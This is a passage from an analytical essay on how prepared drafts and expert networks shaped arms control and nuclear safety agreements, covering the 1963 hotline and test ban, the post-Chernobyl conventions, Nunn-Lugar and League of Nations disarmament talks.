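The record of arms control agreements is much longer. Wan and colleagues sorted their 128 agreements into four categories by how far anyone could check compliance. Agreements in the top category give inspectors a right of access. Under those in the second, states report on themselves. Those in the third only let members raise concerns, and the large group in the last has no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with inspectors in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and only two in the 2010s.

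The cluster of agreements looks like a policy window opened by political change rather than by a sudden disaster. The Cold War ended, governments changed across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up, all of which belong to Kingdon's politics stream. Some of the proposals predated these events, as diplomats had been working on a chemical weapons ban since 1980 and on START since 1982.

Wan and colleagues counted dates, which can't show what caused the peak. They attribute it to trust and a sense of vulnerability, but they didn't measure either. Part of the later drop may reflect earlier success, since states that have banned chemical weapons don't need a second treaty to ban them. Wan and colleagues also suggest that rivals built the most durable inspection systems when they had no other way to detect cheating. This doesn't fit the United States and the Soviet Union, which had both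 used spy satellites since the 1960s.

The sorting is also rough. The top category is supposed to require an independent body such as the IAEA, but it includes New START, under which Americans and Russians inspected each other. Wan and colleagues did the analysis at a two-day research event in April 2026, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to lapse in February 2021, about two weeks after Joe Biden became president. Biden wanted to keep it, and the treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, so the two governments could agree within days without negotiating anything new. But inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the extension ran out in February 2026, the treaty allowed no further extension, and the two largest nuclear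 arsenals had no formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

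## From stored draft to signed agreement

Governments coming out of a crisis usually have to write more than the New START extension required. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months to sign a hotline agreement and nine to sign a partial ban on nuclear tests. After the reactor explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, governments adopted two conventions in 153 days but needed eight years for a third. Each agreement built on earlier work, ranging from a bare idea to a nearly finished text, so comparing the dates gives some indication of how much time a stored draft saves.

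### The hotline

*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy and Khrushchev communicated during the Cuban crisis through ordinary diplomatic channels, where messages sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets intended. Either leader might have started a nuclear war by misreading the other, though neither wanted one.

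The idea of a direct link between the two governments went back at least to 1958, but it made no progress then. On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the crisis ended, the United States proposed it to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva, in a working paper on how accidents and misunderstandings could lead to war. The Soviet Union accepted the proposal on 5 April 1963. On 20 June the two governments signed an agreement to set up the link, which was their first bilateral arms control agreement. The link, a teletype line that carried typed messages, began working on 30 August.

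The Soviet government took almost four months to reply, longer than the eleven weeks the two sides then needed to settle the terms. The earlier proposal can't have saved them much work, because a hotline is simple to describe and Miller mentions no text from 1958. The crisis mattered because it made both governments want a link they had not wanted enough before. Although the hotline is therefore good evidence that a crisis can change minds, it does little to support the case for keeping drafts ready.

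The hotline also did less to calm crises than its designers had hoped. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the two governments exchanged twenty messages over it, mostly about a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action, and President Johnson responded by moving the American fleet towards Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger used the line to pressure Moscow over the war between India and Pakistan. Miller still thinks the hotline is worth having as insurance.

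### Ten days in Moscow

Negotiators had many more documents to draw on when they met in Moscow in July 1963 to discuss a test ban. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been arguing about a ban since 1958, and Jacobson and Stein show that much of the argument concerned the design of an inspectorate. The Western plan would have put 61 staff in each of the roughly 170 control posts that the Geneva scientists had proposed. That came to about 10,000 people, at a time when the whole UN Secretariat employed a little over 4,000. Under the first Soviet plan, each country would have staffed its own posts, with one or two foreign officers watching.

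By 12 May 1960, in Jacobson and Stein's judgement, the two sides had a framework both could accept, although they still disagreed about the number of inspections and how long to suspend small underground tests. Many people expected a summit later that month to settle the rest, but the Soviet Union had just shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

The 1963 treaty includes none of the planned inspectorate and relies on each side to detect the other's tests from outside its territory. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered a ban on atmospheric tests on this basis in September 1961, but the Soviet Union refused. On 27 August 1962 their governments tried again with two drafts, one banning all tests and the other, the four-page *Draft treaty* (1962), banning all except underground tests. The next day, according to the ENDC record, the American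 delegate said that his government would sign either.

The partial draft then went unused for more than ten months, including during the Cuban crisis. The Soviet government refused a partial ban unless it came with an unverified promise to stop underground tests as well. Khrushchev dropped this condition only in a speech on 2 July 1963. Even then, the Americans prepared mainly to discuss a full ban in Moscow. The delegation brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but his hosts said that every Soviet seismologist was out of town or busy.

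Khrushchev opened the talks on 15 July with a short draft that closely resembled the Soviet draft of October 1958 but covered fewer kinds of test. The Western delegates replied with their text from the previous August. After a few days they gave up on a full ban, and all three delegations agreed to work from the Western text. In *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, Harriman and Fisher went through the August draft article by article, noting what the Soviet side had accepted. Their wording for the first article is close to that of the signed treaty in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty*. The delegates initialled the treaty on 25 July, ten days after the talks opened.

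They made two large changes to the draft. The Western text had allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, but the Soviet Union would not accept this. Harriman and Fisher planned to give up this article in return for a clause on withdrawal. Kennedy agreed to drop it, though he knew the Atomic Energy Commission would object, and in exchange the West got an easier procedure for amending the treaty.

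Negotiating the withdrawal clause took two days. The old draft required a conference of all the parties and a wait of up to 120 days. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no clause because he thought any sovereign state could leave when it liked. The final version lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

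The treaty clearly descends from the August draft, because all the parties agreed to start from it and a telegram records that agreement. It is less certain how much time the draft saved, because the treaty is short and the delegates could have started from Khrushchev's text instead. The harder work had probably taken place in Washington, where a committee of government agencies spent April to July 1962 reworking the American position. The negotiators did not have to repeat those arguments during their ten days in Moscow in 1963. A reasonable guess is that the earlier work saved a few months.

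The agreement also depended on a Soviet change of mind in July, which a draft could not bring about. The Cuban crisis and Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June, which Khrushchev praised, may each have contributed. The quarrel between the Soviet and Chinese communist parties had also become bitter. The Soviet party published its grievances the day before the test ban talks opened, while a Chinese delegation was still in Moscow. DocsTeach's *Test Ban Treaty* counts eight years of effort before the signing on 5 August, and attributes the uneven progress partly to the ups and downs of East-West relations.

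The Western governments also benefited from having drafted a weaker text as a fallback to the full ban they preferred. If they had drafted only their first choice, as the American planners of 1946 had done, they would have arrived in Moscow with nothing the Soviet Union was willing to sign.

### How voluntary guidelines became treaties

The Soviet government did not officially tell the IAEA about Chernobyl until two days after the explosion, when radiation had already spread over much of Europe. Governments had discussed this danger for years. According to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the United States tried between 1981 and 1984 to persuade other countries to negotiate a treaty on emergency help after nuclear accidents. Many thought a treaty would intrude on their affairs, and they settled for nonbinding advice.

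The IAEA published this advice in two booklets. *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) suggested terms on which one country could send experts and equipment to another. *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered when and how to warn neighbouring countries. Both offered models for agreements between individual countries. GAO found that, as of April 1987, no countries had negotiated such an assistance agreement through the IAEA.

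The booklets of guidelines were more useful as drafts for binding agreements. On 21 May 1986, less than four weeks after the accident, the IAEA's Board of Governors called for two such agreements that would incorporate the guidelines. The agency's staff wrote working drafts, which an IAEA volume on the negotiation prints with both sets of guidelines. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, and a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted the two conventions on 26 September.

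The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains both texts and a record of the experts' last meeting. Comparing the conventions with the guidelines shows how much the drafters kept.

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents to report | Any release that might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Nearly the same test, as a legal duty |
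| Information to send | The facility, the accident, the release, weather and water conditions, protective measures, radiation readings | The same items, plus the assumed cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
| Contact points | Available 24 hours a day, with frequent tests of the channels | Available continuously, with no duty to test |
| Joint emergency planning | A whole chapter, including exercises and compatible protective measures | No equivalent |
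| Control of foreign helpers | Overall control with the country that asked for help; day-to-day control with the team's own leader | The same division |
| Contaminated equipment | The host cleans it before return, if asked and if able | The same duty with the same qualification |
| Claims against helpers | The host deals with them | The same, plus compensation for the helpers' losses, but states may opt out |
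| Ending the assistance | Either side may request it, after consultation and in writing | Almost identical wording |

The clause about contaminated equipment is the best sign in the wording that the signed agreement came from the stored draft, because it is so specific and has nearly the same qualification in both texts. Even without that clause, the Board's instruction proves the connection.

With so much of the text already available, the experts had time to debate whether states must also report accidents with nuclear weapons, which the guidelines had not addressed. Most delegations wanted a duty to report every accident with cross-border effects. Until the day before the meeting closed, the American delegate's instructions forbade any mention of weapons. On the last day, the experts compromised on a short additional article under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the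 main rule leaves out. The five nuclear powers later promised to do so voluntarily.

The rules on entry into force also saved time, because each convention needed the consent of only three states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, still cannot take effect until certain named countries ratify it. The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention the following February.

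The guidelines contributed less than they might seem to. The assistance booklet took nearly two years from the Board's first resolution to publication, but the expert meetings behind it lasted only two working weeks. Frightened governments could probably have done the same work in a few months. The American delegate told the closing meeting that both sets of guidelines had existed for some time, but the international community had not been ready for conventions. The Austrian delegate said that turning the guidelines into draft treaties had taken considerable political will.

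### A fast treaty with a weak trigger

Several of the experts who approved the notification convention in August 1986 thought it had a serious flaw. It requires a government to give warning only if radioactive material is likely to cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The Dutch expert pointed out that the country where the accident happens decides both questions, at least at first. The Italian expert refused to join the consensus on this article. Experts from Switzerland, Portugal and Canada complained that nobody had defined "radiological safety significance". GAO reports that France and Italy doubted whether the convention would prevent another delay like the one after Chernobyl.

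The Soviet explanation for that delay suggests they had a point. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* reports that Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, maintained that the authorities had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. A government that sincerely made the same mistake could stay silent without breaking the new convention.

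The disputed phrase came from the guidelines. The experts had written it in 1984 for neighbouring countries that would work out the details between themselves. They had also included a firmer rule. If a plant's emergency plan required alerting outside authorities, and its emergency zone crossed a border, the neighbouring government should be told at once. The convention kept only the vague phrase. The firmer rule would not have helped Sweden, which lies far outside any emergency zone around Chernobyl, but it did remove some of the discretion.

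Switzerland, Austria and Italy proposed a broader alternative that would require a government to warn others as soon as it took emergency measures to protect its own people. This would have covered Chernobyl, where the authorities evacuated a nearby town the day after the explosion. Some delegations replied that the proposal went beyond the Board's instructions. A stored draft can make improvements like this harder to adopt, because negotiators in a hurry treat its wording as the default.

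The convention has defenders too. The US State Department told GAO that a numerical threshold would require officials to make almost instant calculations from poor data, and that a strict definition might discourage honest reporting. Sweden's expert observed that no earlier multilateral treaty had imposed such duties. Finland and the Soviet Union used the convention as a reference point for their own early-warning agreement in January 1987.

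The agreement's legal force was itself an improvement on the notification guidelines, which the Soviet Union knew about but ignored in 1986. Soviet representatives had attended the May 1984 meeting where the guidelines were written. The Los Angeles Times says that the Soviet Union helped draft them, while an IAEA official told GAO that it took no active part. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, would say only that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". He described the agreed text as the common denominator that governments could achieve at the time.

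### The convention that took eight years

Neither of the 1986 conventions did anything to prevent accidents. Chernobyl also led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires countries to regulate their power stations according to basic safety principles, but governments did not adopt it until June 1994.

In 1986 there was no draft convention on the subject, but the IAEA had published 60 codes and guides on the siting, design and operation of nuclear power stations. Few governments had accepted them as binding. In a 1983 survey of 62 countries that had nuclear power or planned to, only nine said they had officially endorsed the standards or used them as legal requirements. Another 19 used them as a source of information.

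After Chernobyl, Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted to make some of these standards compulsory and send inspectors to check compliance. In November 1986 the agency brought together more than 170 experts from 48 countries, partly to discuss whether this could work. The United States and many others objected that safety was each country's responsibility. They thought international inspection would be expensive and of doubtful benefit, and they feared that common rules would be set at the lowest standard everyone could accept. Blix believed that governments could turn some of the standards into binding minimum rules, but by the time of GAO's study nobody had made a specific proposal.

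Warning its neighbours requires little of a government, and it usually wants the same from them, whereas compulsory safety rules could force it to rebuild or close a power station. This difference in subject explains much of the difference in speed. It may also explain why notification and assistance already had guidelines, since the agency could get experts to agree on those subjects before the accident. Having a draft ready is therefore partly a sign that the subject was easy to agree on.

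Drafting the safety convention took about two years of the eight-year delay. Experts wrote it in a series of meetings between 1992 and 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up and Western governments had become worried about the reactors it left behind. If governments still needed the other six years to want a convention, even a perfect draft in 1986 would have saved only about two years.

That reasoning may slightly underestimate the value of drafts. The 1994 convention has no inspectors or detailed technical standards. Countries report on their own safety measures and question one another at regular meetings, which avoids most of the American objections from 1986. If somebody had offered this milder version in the months after Chernobyl, while others were asking for compulsory inspection, governments might have accepted it as a compromise. Nobody can show that they would have, but the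 two test ban drafts of August 1962 suggest that it can be worth keeping a modest text alongside an ambitious one.

### Drafts against competence, in assumed numbers

The cases suggest that speed matters, but they can't show whether money is better spent on a draft for one kind of crisis or on people who could respond to any kind. A simple calculation helps show what that choice depends on. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions, except for the five months, which is roughly how long the Chernobyl conventions took.

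Suppose that a policy window stays open for 12 months on average and has about an 8% chance of closing in any month, however long it has been open. An agreement that takes D months then has a probability of exp(−D/12) of being signed before the window closes. That probability is 66% if the agreement takes 5 months, but 5% if people start from nothing and need 36 months.

Now suppose that a campaigner can pay for one of two things.

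- A finished draft cuts the time to 5 months if it fits the crisis, but there is only a 30% chance that it does. Otherwise the work takes 36 months. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 66% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 23%.
- A competent staff cuts the time to 18 months in any crisis, which gives a chance of about 22%.

The draft and the staff are practically equal, and either is more than four times as good as doing nothing. The result depends on the length of the window. The last column below shows how likely the draft must be to fit for it to do as well as the staff.

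| Average window | No preparation | Draft with a 30% chance of fitting | Competent staff | Chance of fitting needed to match the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | under 1% | 13% | 5% | 11% |
| 12 months | 5% | 23% | 22% | 28% |
| 24 months | 22% | 40% | 47% | 42% |

When windows are short, even a good staff usually finishes too late, so it is better to rely on a stored draft and risk that it doesn't fit the crisis. A staff with a long window has time to write what the crisis requires, and a stored draft for the wrong crisis looks like a waste. The choice also depends on how quickly the staff can work. With a 12-month window, a staff that needs 12 months would succeed 37% of the time, while one that needs 24 months would succeed only 14% of the time.

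Drafts are therefore most useful when the next crisis is easy to foresee. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, anyone working on nuclear safety could expect another reactor accident somewhere, and it would raise the same questions about warnings and help. The chance that the guidelines would fit was therefore much higher than 30%. For a technology whose failures nobody has seen yet, the chance could easily be below 30%, which would favour Dafoe's pool of adaptable experts.

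Funding both drafts and staff raises the chance to about 35% with a 12-month window, because the staff can step in when the draft doesn't fit. Drafts and staff are also less separate in practice than in this calculation. The IAEA, by then almost thirty years old, could turn its guidelines into draft treaties in two months because it had lawyers and engineers who knew them. The meetings for the assistance guidelines took only two working weeks, so an organisation that already has the staff can add a draft quite cheaply.

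The calculation leaves out opposition and second chances, both of which mattered in the real cases. It counts every month as drafting time, but opposition caused most of the delay to the safety convention, and a better text or staff would not necessarily have overcome it. The calculation also assumes that each proposal gets only one chance. The test ban came close in 1960, failed when the summit collapsed, and got another chance three years later. Where chances recur, a campaigner can work more slowly, provided that somebody keeps the draft and remembers why the last attempt failed.

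## The Nunn-Lugar programme of 1991

A rejected proposal can get a second chance much sooner than the test ban did. In November 1991 an American plan to help the Soviet Union secure and destroy its nuclear weapons failed in Congress, and twelve days later the Senate passed a revised version by 86 votes to 8. The resulting law is usually called the Nunn-Lugar Act, after Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. The case includes all the parts of the argument: a failed proposal, experts whom foundations had supported for years, friendships across the Cold War divide, and a crisis.

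### Weapons in a collapsing state

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within days, but it weakened the central government, and the republics began to break away. The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. Newman's doctoral thesis, *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2001), notes that four republics had long-range weapons on their territory: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Fourteen of the fifteen republics had tactical weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells and mines. A new government might keep the weapons it found, soldiers might sell one, or unpaid scientists might go to work for another country.

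Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at a conference in Budapest during the coup. Andrei Kokoshin, a Soviet defence analyst he knew from earlier exchanges, telephoned and urged him to come to Moscow. *Sen. Sam Nunn* (Budjeryn, 2017) records Nunn's account of the visit. He asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear arsenal during his captivity, and Gorbachev did not answer. On the flight home, Nunn and his staff worked out the idea for a bill.

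As a young senator in the mid-1970s, Nunn had visited NATO bases, where officers told him in confidence about drug and alcohol problems among the troops guarding nuclear weapons. He now thought the loss of an empire would demoralise Soviet soldiers far more than Vietnam had demoralised American ones.

### The first bill

Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House of Representatives, proposed on 28 August to move $1 billion from the defence budget into humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union. Nunn joined him in September and added help with dismantling weapons to the proposal. The two chairmen inserted their package into the annual defence bill in early November, while negotiators were reconciling the House and Senate versions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* (1991), Aspin and Nunn had negotiated it secretly with Defense Secretary Dick Cheney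 and two senior White House officials.

The United States was in a recession, and a Democrat had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by campaigning on problems at home. Senator Alfonse D'Amato accused Aspin and Nunn of playing "Santa Claus to the Soviet Union". Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Cheney that Republicans would vote against the whole defence bill if the aid stayed in it. Cheney, who had helped to write the package, called it foolish. President George H. W. Bush said he had no objection to the aid but would not ask for it.

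Nunn withdrew the package on 13 November. He told reporters he would try again early in 1992 but feared election-year politics would defeat him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*.

### Twelve days in November

Ashton Carter, a physicist who directed a security research centre at Harvard, had meanwhile been studying the same danger with colleagues. Their report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, explained how control over the arsenal could fail as the country broke up and recommended an American programme of assistance. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded this work as part of a joint project with William Perry's group at Stanford and John Steinbruner's at the Brookings Institution. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collects the participants' accounts of what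 happened next.

On 19 November Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter summarised the report. The senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme, and Carter stayed behind with three of their aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated his briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators. The Senate passed the bill on 25 November as an amendment to an unrelated law on conventional forces in Europe, and Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

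| | Aspin-Nunn package | Nunn-Lugar amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $1 billion | Up to $500 million, which Congress then cut to $400 million |
| Purpose | Food and medicine, dismantling weapons, retraining officers and scientists, converting arms factories | Destroying, moving, storing and guarding weapons, and preventing their spread |
| Sponsors | Two Democratic committee chairmen | Nunn and Lugar, with about two dozen senators from both parties |
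| Main justification | Preventing chaos and encouraging the Soviet military to demobilise | American self-defence |
| Route | Added in the final negotiations, without a floor debate | Debated in the Senate after consultation with both parties |

The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) shows how the sponsors made the new version acceptable. The president had to certify that a republic was committed to six conditions, including spending its own resources on the work and respecting human rights, before it could receive any money. Senator Jesse Helms, who later forced the arms control agency to merge with the State Department, suggested that the Americans should be able to verify the destruction, and became a co-sponsor. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, assured West Virginia voters that he did not regard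 the money as foreign aid.

The content changed less than this suggests. On the same day, the Senate voted 87 to 7 for a separate amendment providing $200 million to fly food and medicine to Soviet cities, which brought the total to $700 million of the $1 billion originally proposed. The security argument wasn't new either, because Nunn had said from the start that the aid would pay for itself by reducing the Soviet threat. Lugar's partnership was new, as was the truce between the parties, which had been using the issue of Soviet aid to attack each other. D'Amato and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat who had said he was outraged by the first package, both voted for the amendment.

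The president's position probably mattered little. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that the White House supported the new version. But when Byrd asked during the debate whether the administration favoured it, Dole said he didn't yet know, and Nunn said only that the administration was not opposed.

### What the Harvard study contributed

The link between the study and the law is well documented. Nunn told the Senate about the three main dangers identified in the study: unsafe control of the weapons by the new governments, their theft or sale, and their spread abroad. Carter had helped to draft the bill, and its findings list the same dangers in almost the same words.

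Nunn therefore took the law's description of the problem from Carter's study. He reused the solution from his own rejected package, which had already offered help with dismantling weapons. Gorbachev and Bush had also both publicly favoured cooperation before the study.

It is harder to establish whether the study also changed votes. Nunn withdrew the first package before the Senate could vote on it, so there is no earlier roll call to compare, and too many other things changed in the twelve days before the second bill passed. Soskis reports that many accounts still treat the failed package as a kind of scientific control, because senators heard Carter's briefing after the first bill failed and before the second passed.

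One competing influence was a series of visits by Soviet officials and analysts. Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country had to destroy 15,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000", and lacked the money and facilities to do it. In the debate, Senator Ted Stevens said that Mikhailov's delegation had made a compelling case, while David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, referred to warnings from American intelligence. Newman places the Soviet visits in the days after the first package failed, which would help to explain the turnaround. Sara Kutchesfahani, a political scientist whom Soskis quotes, dates Mikhailov's talk to about 24 October. If she is right, some senators had heard his appeal before the package failed, so the appeal alone can't explain why they changed their minds afterwards.

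Newman considers the study's exact influence unclear but thinks it probably won over some undecided senators. That is reasonable, because Nunn didn't need convincing, but a senator who feared his voters could cite a Harvard report to justify sending money to Moscow.

### Three kinds of foundation influence

Soskis distinguishes three ways the foundations helped. They paid for the study, brought its authors and the senators together, and supported the field over the previous decade. The evidence is best for the first two, but even there it shows what the foundations did more clearly than it shows that their help was necessary.

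Nobody disputes that foundations paid for the study or that senators used it, but Soskis could not establish whether Harvard would have produced something similar without the grants. A former member of Carter's centre, who later became a senior official, told Kutchesfahani that without the study, Congress might have had nothing to put in its bill. He also said the Harvard group could never have turned its ideas into law without the senators.

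Several participants also confirm that Hamburg arranged the meeting of 19 November, and one called him its "principal instigator". But Carter and Perry recalled that they had already met both senators often at events Carnegie had sponsored, so Nunn's staff could have called Carter themselves. Hamburg's main contribution was probably to act quickly. The meeting took place six days after the first package failed, when Congress was about to adjourn for the year.

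The decade of support before Nunn-Lugar is the least documented. Carnegie started a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and the MacArthur and W. Alton Jones foundations also funded the field. In 1989 MacArthur gave Brookings $5 million over five years, which supported much of the research on what its scholars called "cooperative security". The foundations also paid for American and Soviet experts to meet, as they had at Pugwash, and for seminars at which members of Congress spent a week with scholars. Soskis found many mentions of this support, but too little detail to show how it shaped the field, and he did not establish how much the foundations spent.

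This support may still have been the most important of the three. Carter's team could hardly have finished a detailed study of Soviet nuclear control three months after the coup if its members had been new to the subject. Nunn recalls that Carnegie also sponsored the Budapest conference he was attending when Kokoshin called. Hamburg's meeting was useful because the people he invited already knew and trusted one another.

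Much of the evidence comes from Carnegie or from people it funded, who had an interest in believing the grants mattered. Their memories are also imperfect. Carter and Perry's memoir, for example, dates the Senate vote to 28 November, three days after it took place. In a case study that Soskis quotes, Scott Kohler warns that treating the law as a direct result of the grants would probably exaggerate the foundations' role.

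### The slow start

The Senate acted quickly, but the Pentagon was slow to carry out the programme. The president certified Russia, Ukraine and Belarus as eligible only in April 1992, and Kazakhstan in June. American officials then had to negotiate a general agreement with each country and a separate one for each kind of project. Congress made $800 million available for the first two fiscal years, but the authority to spend $330 million of it expired before the Pentagon could use it.

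Some of the delay came from the provisions that had won votes. The certification rules reassured senators who distrusted Moscow, but they required each country to qualify again every year. Another clause directed the Pentagon to use American technology and technicians where feasible, which officials took as guidance to spend the money in the United States. Newman thinks the clause was probably crucial to getting the law through Congress, but it led to competitive bidding, appeals and long shipments.

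The Bush administration had little enthusiasm for the programme. Aspin later said administration officials had not wanted to spend the money because "it wasn't their idea". The money also had to come from the Pentagon's existing operations and maintenance budget, which gave other parts of the department a reason to resist.

This changed after Bill Clinton became president in January 1993. Aspin became defence secretary and Perry succeeded him a year later, while Carter became the assistant secretary directly responsible for the programme. It received its own line in the defence budget and a new name, Cooperative Threat Reduction.

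### What the programme destroyed

By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. In 1994 the programme also moved 600 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for dozens of bombs, from a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan to the United States. *The Nunn-Lugar Vision*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Nunn co-founded, gives the totals as of October 2012.

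| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 7,610 |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 902 |
| Silos for these missiles eliminated | 498 |
| Mobile launchers destroyed | 191 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 684 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles eliminated | 492 |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 |
| Bombers eliminated | 155 |

A deactivated warhead has not necessarily been dismantled. During the programme's first five years, Russian officials said they neither needed nor wanted American help dismantling warheads, so the programme mostly destroyed the missiles, launchers and aircraft that would have carried them. Many members of Congress did not notice the difference between deactivating and dismantling a warhead. Newman suspects this helped the programme keep its funding, because opponents could otherwise have objected that the most dangerous part of each weapon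 might still be intact.

The totals also include many missiles and launchers that the START treaties required Russia to eliminate anyway. The American money was meant to help it do so sooner. The programme can be credited with speeding up this work and with any work Russia would otherwise have left undone, but nobody has a good estimate of how much that was.

### The critics' case

In the mid-1990s the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, called on Congress to end the funding. It argued that the emergency had passed and that the programme had done very little about nuclear weapons while paying for side projects such as housing for former Soviet officers. It also thought the aid might be harmful, because covering some of the Russian military's expenses could let Russia spend more on modern weapons or on its war in Chechnya.

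Some in Congress also distrusted the Russian government. The Moscow Times' *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut* reports that the House voted 244 to 180 to stop the aid unless Clinton could certify that Russia had no offensive biological weapons programme.

The Pentagon replied to the argument about Russian spending by saying that the money went to American companies, which supplied goods and services. Officials told Newman that these companies received about 95 per cent of the work. This made theft harder, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a recipient that would otherwise have bought the equipment still saves money. Nunn says that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were struggling to feed their people and would not have given priority to disarmament, so the aid probably freed little money there. The objection applies better to Russia, which had treaty obligations to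 meet. But if the programme achieved as little as Cato said, it can't have saved the Russian army much money.

The complaint about slow progress was fair in the early years but became much weaker as the totals grew. The National Security Archive, which collects and publishes declassified documents, now calls the programme a towering success, though Nunn and his organisation supported the Archive's research on it. The Archive adds that many of the original records remain secret in both countries. Russia withdrew from the programme in 2012, saying it no longer needed foreign aid. Nunn thinks the Americans had insisted on being the senior partner for too long.

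### How much later would Congress have acted?

Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar law without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. Nunn nearly fits Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur, since he had a proposal, a powerful post and a plan to try again early in 1992. Byrd expected the next suitable spending bill around February.

Without the network, the administration would probably have taken longer to act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Former Soviet Union and U.S. Foreign Assistance in 1992* describes Congress pressing the administration to propose a broader aid programme for the new republics. Bush announced one on 1 April 1992, a week after a House committee had introduced its own bill, and Congress passed the legislation later that year. These dates suggest that without the network the law would have come three months to a year later. Congress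 might also have refused in an election year, although the breakup of the Soviet Union would by then have strengthened Nunn's case.

A delay of a few months might not have mattered much, because the programme secured very little nuclear material in its first months, though Soskis suggests that a delay could have left material unsecured. The tactical weapons, which were the most widely scattered and which Nunn and Lugar had stressed in the debate, soon went back to Russia without the programme's help. An early promise of money may have been more useful in the talks with Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, where Nunn believes it had a large psychological effect as well as an economic one.

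The network probably made a larger difference after 1992. By Nunn's account, the programme gained momentum only under Clinton and Perry. Perry might well have reached high office without Carnegie's grants, but by the time he and Carter came to the Pentagon, they had studied the Soviet arsenal, helped get the law passed and travelled to Russia and Ukraine with its sponsors, on a trip Carnegie paid for in March 1992. After the trip, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to let the programme fund defence conversion, environmental clean-up and housing for officers, which they had left out of the November bill to get it passed.

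## When preparation did not help, and what the cases prove

Nunn had a draft, friends in Moscow and a frightening crisis, and his law passed. Others have prepared for longer and achieved nothing. In at least one crisis, the people with the best-prepared drafts wanted measures that many arms controllers would have opposed.

### Five years of drafting for the League of Nations

The Treaty of Versailles disarmed Germany in 1919 and described this as the start of a general limitation of armaments. In December 1925 the League of Nations set up a Preparatory Commission to plan a disarmament conference. The United States took part although it never joined the League, and the Soviet Union sent delegates from 1927. Military experts spent years on questions such as whether trained reservists counted as soldiers and whether limits on spending could replace limits on the number of guns.

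The commission finished a draft convention in December 1930. The draft listed what governments would limit, including troops, warships, aircraft and spending on equipment, and proposed a permanent body to monitor compliance. But it left most of the numbers blank for the conference to fill in. Germany rejected the draft, largely because one article preserved the special limits that the Treaty of Versailles had imposed on Germany.

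The real dispute was about the missing numbers. Germany wanted equality with the other powers, whether the others disarmed or it rearmed. France had a smaller population than Germany and remembered two German invasions, so it would not cut its army without a firm promise of help from Britain or the United States, which neither would give.

About 60 states met in Geneva in February 1932 to negotiate disarmament. By then Japan had occupied Manchuria and was attacking Shanghai, and the Nazis had become the second-largest party in the German parliament. Britain did not propose specific limits for each army until March 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor. Germany left the conference and the League of Nations that October, and the talks ended without agreement in 1934.

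The long preparation may have done some harm. Relations between France and Germany were at their best in the late 1920s, while the commission was still arguing about reservists. Governments that didn't want to decide could refer the question to another committee. Still, the two countries' basic demands were much the same in 1926 as in 1932, so an earlier conference would probably have failed too, though less dramatically.

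### The biological weapons protocol

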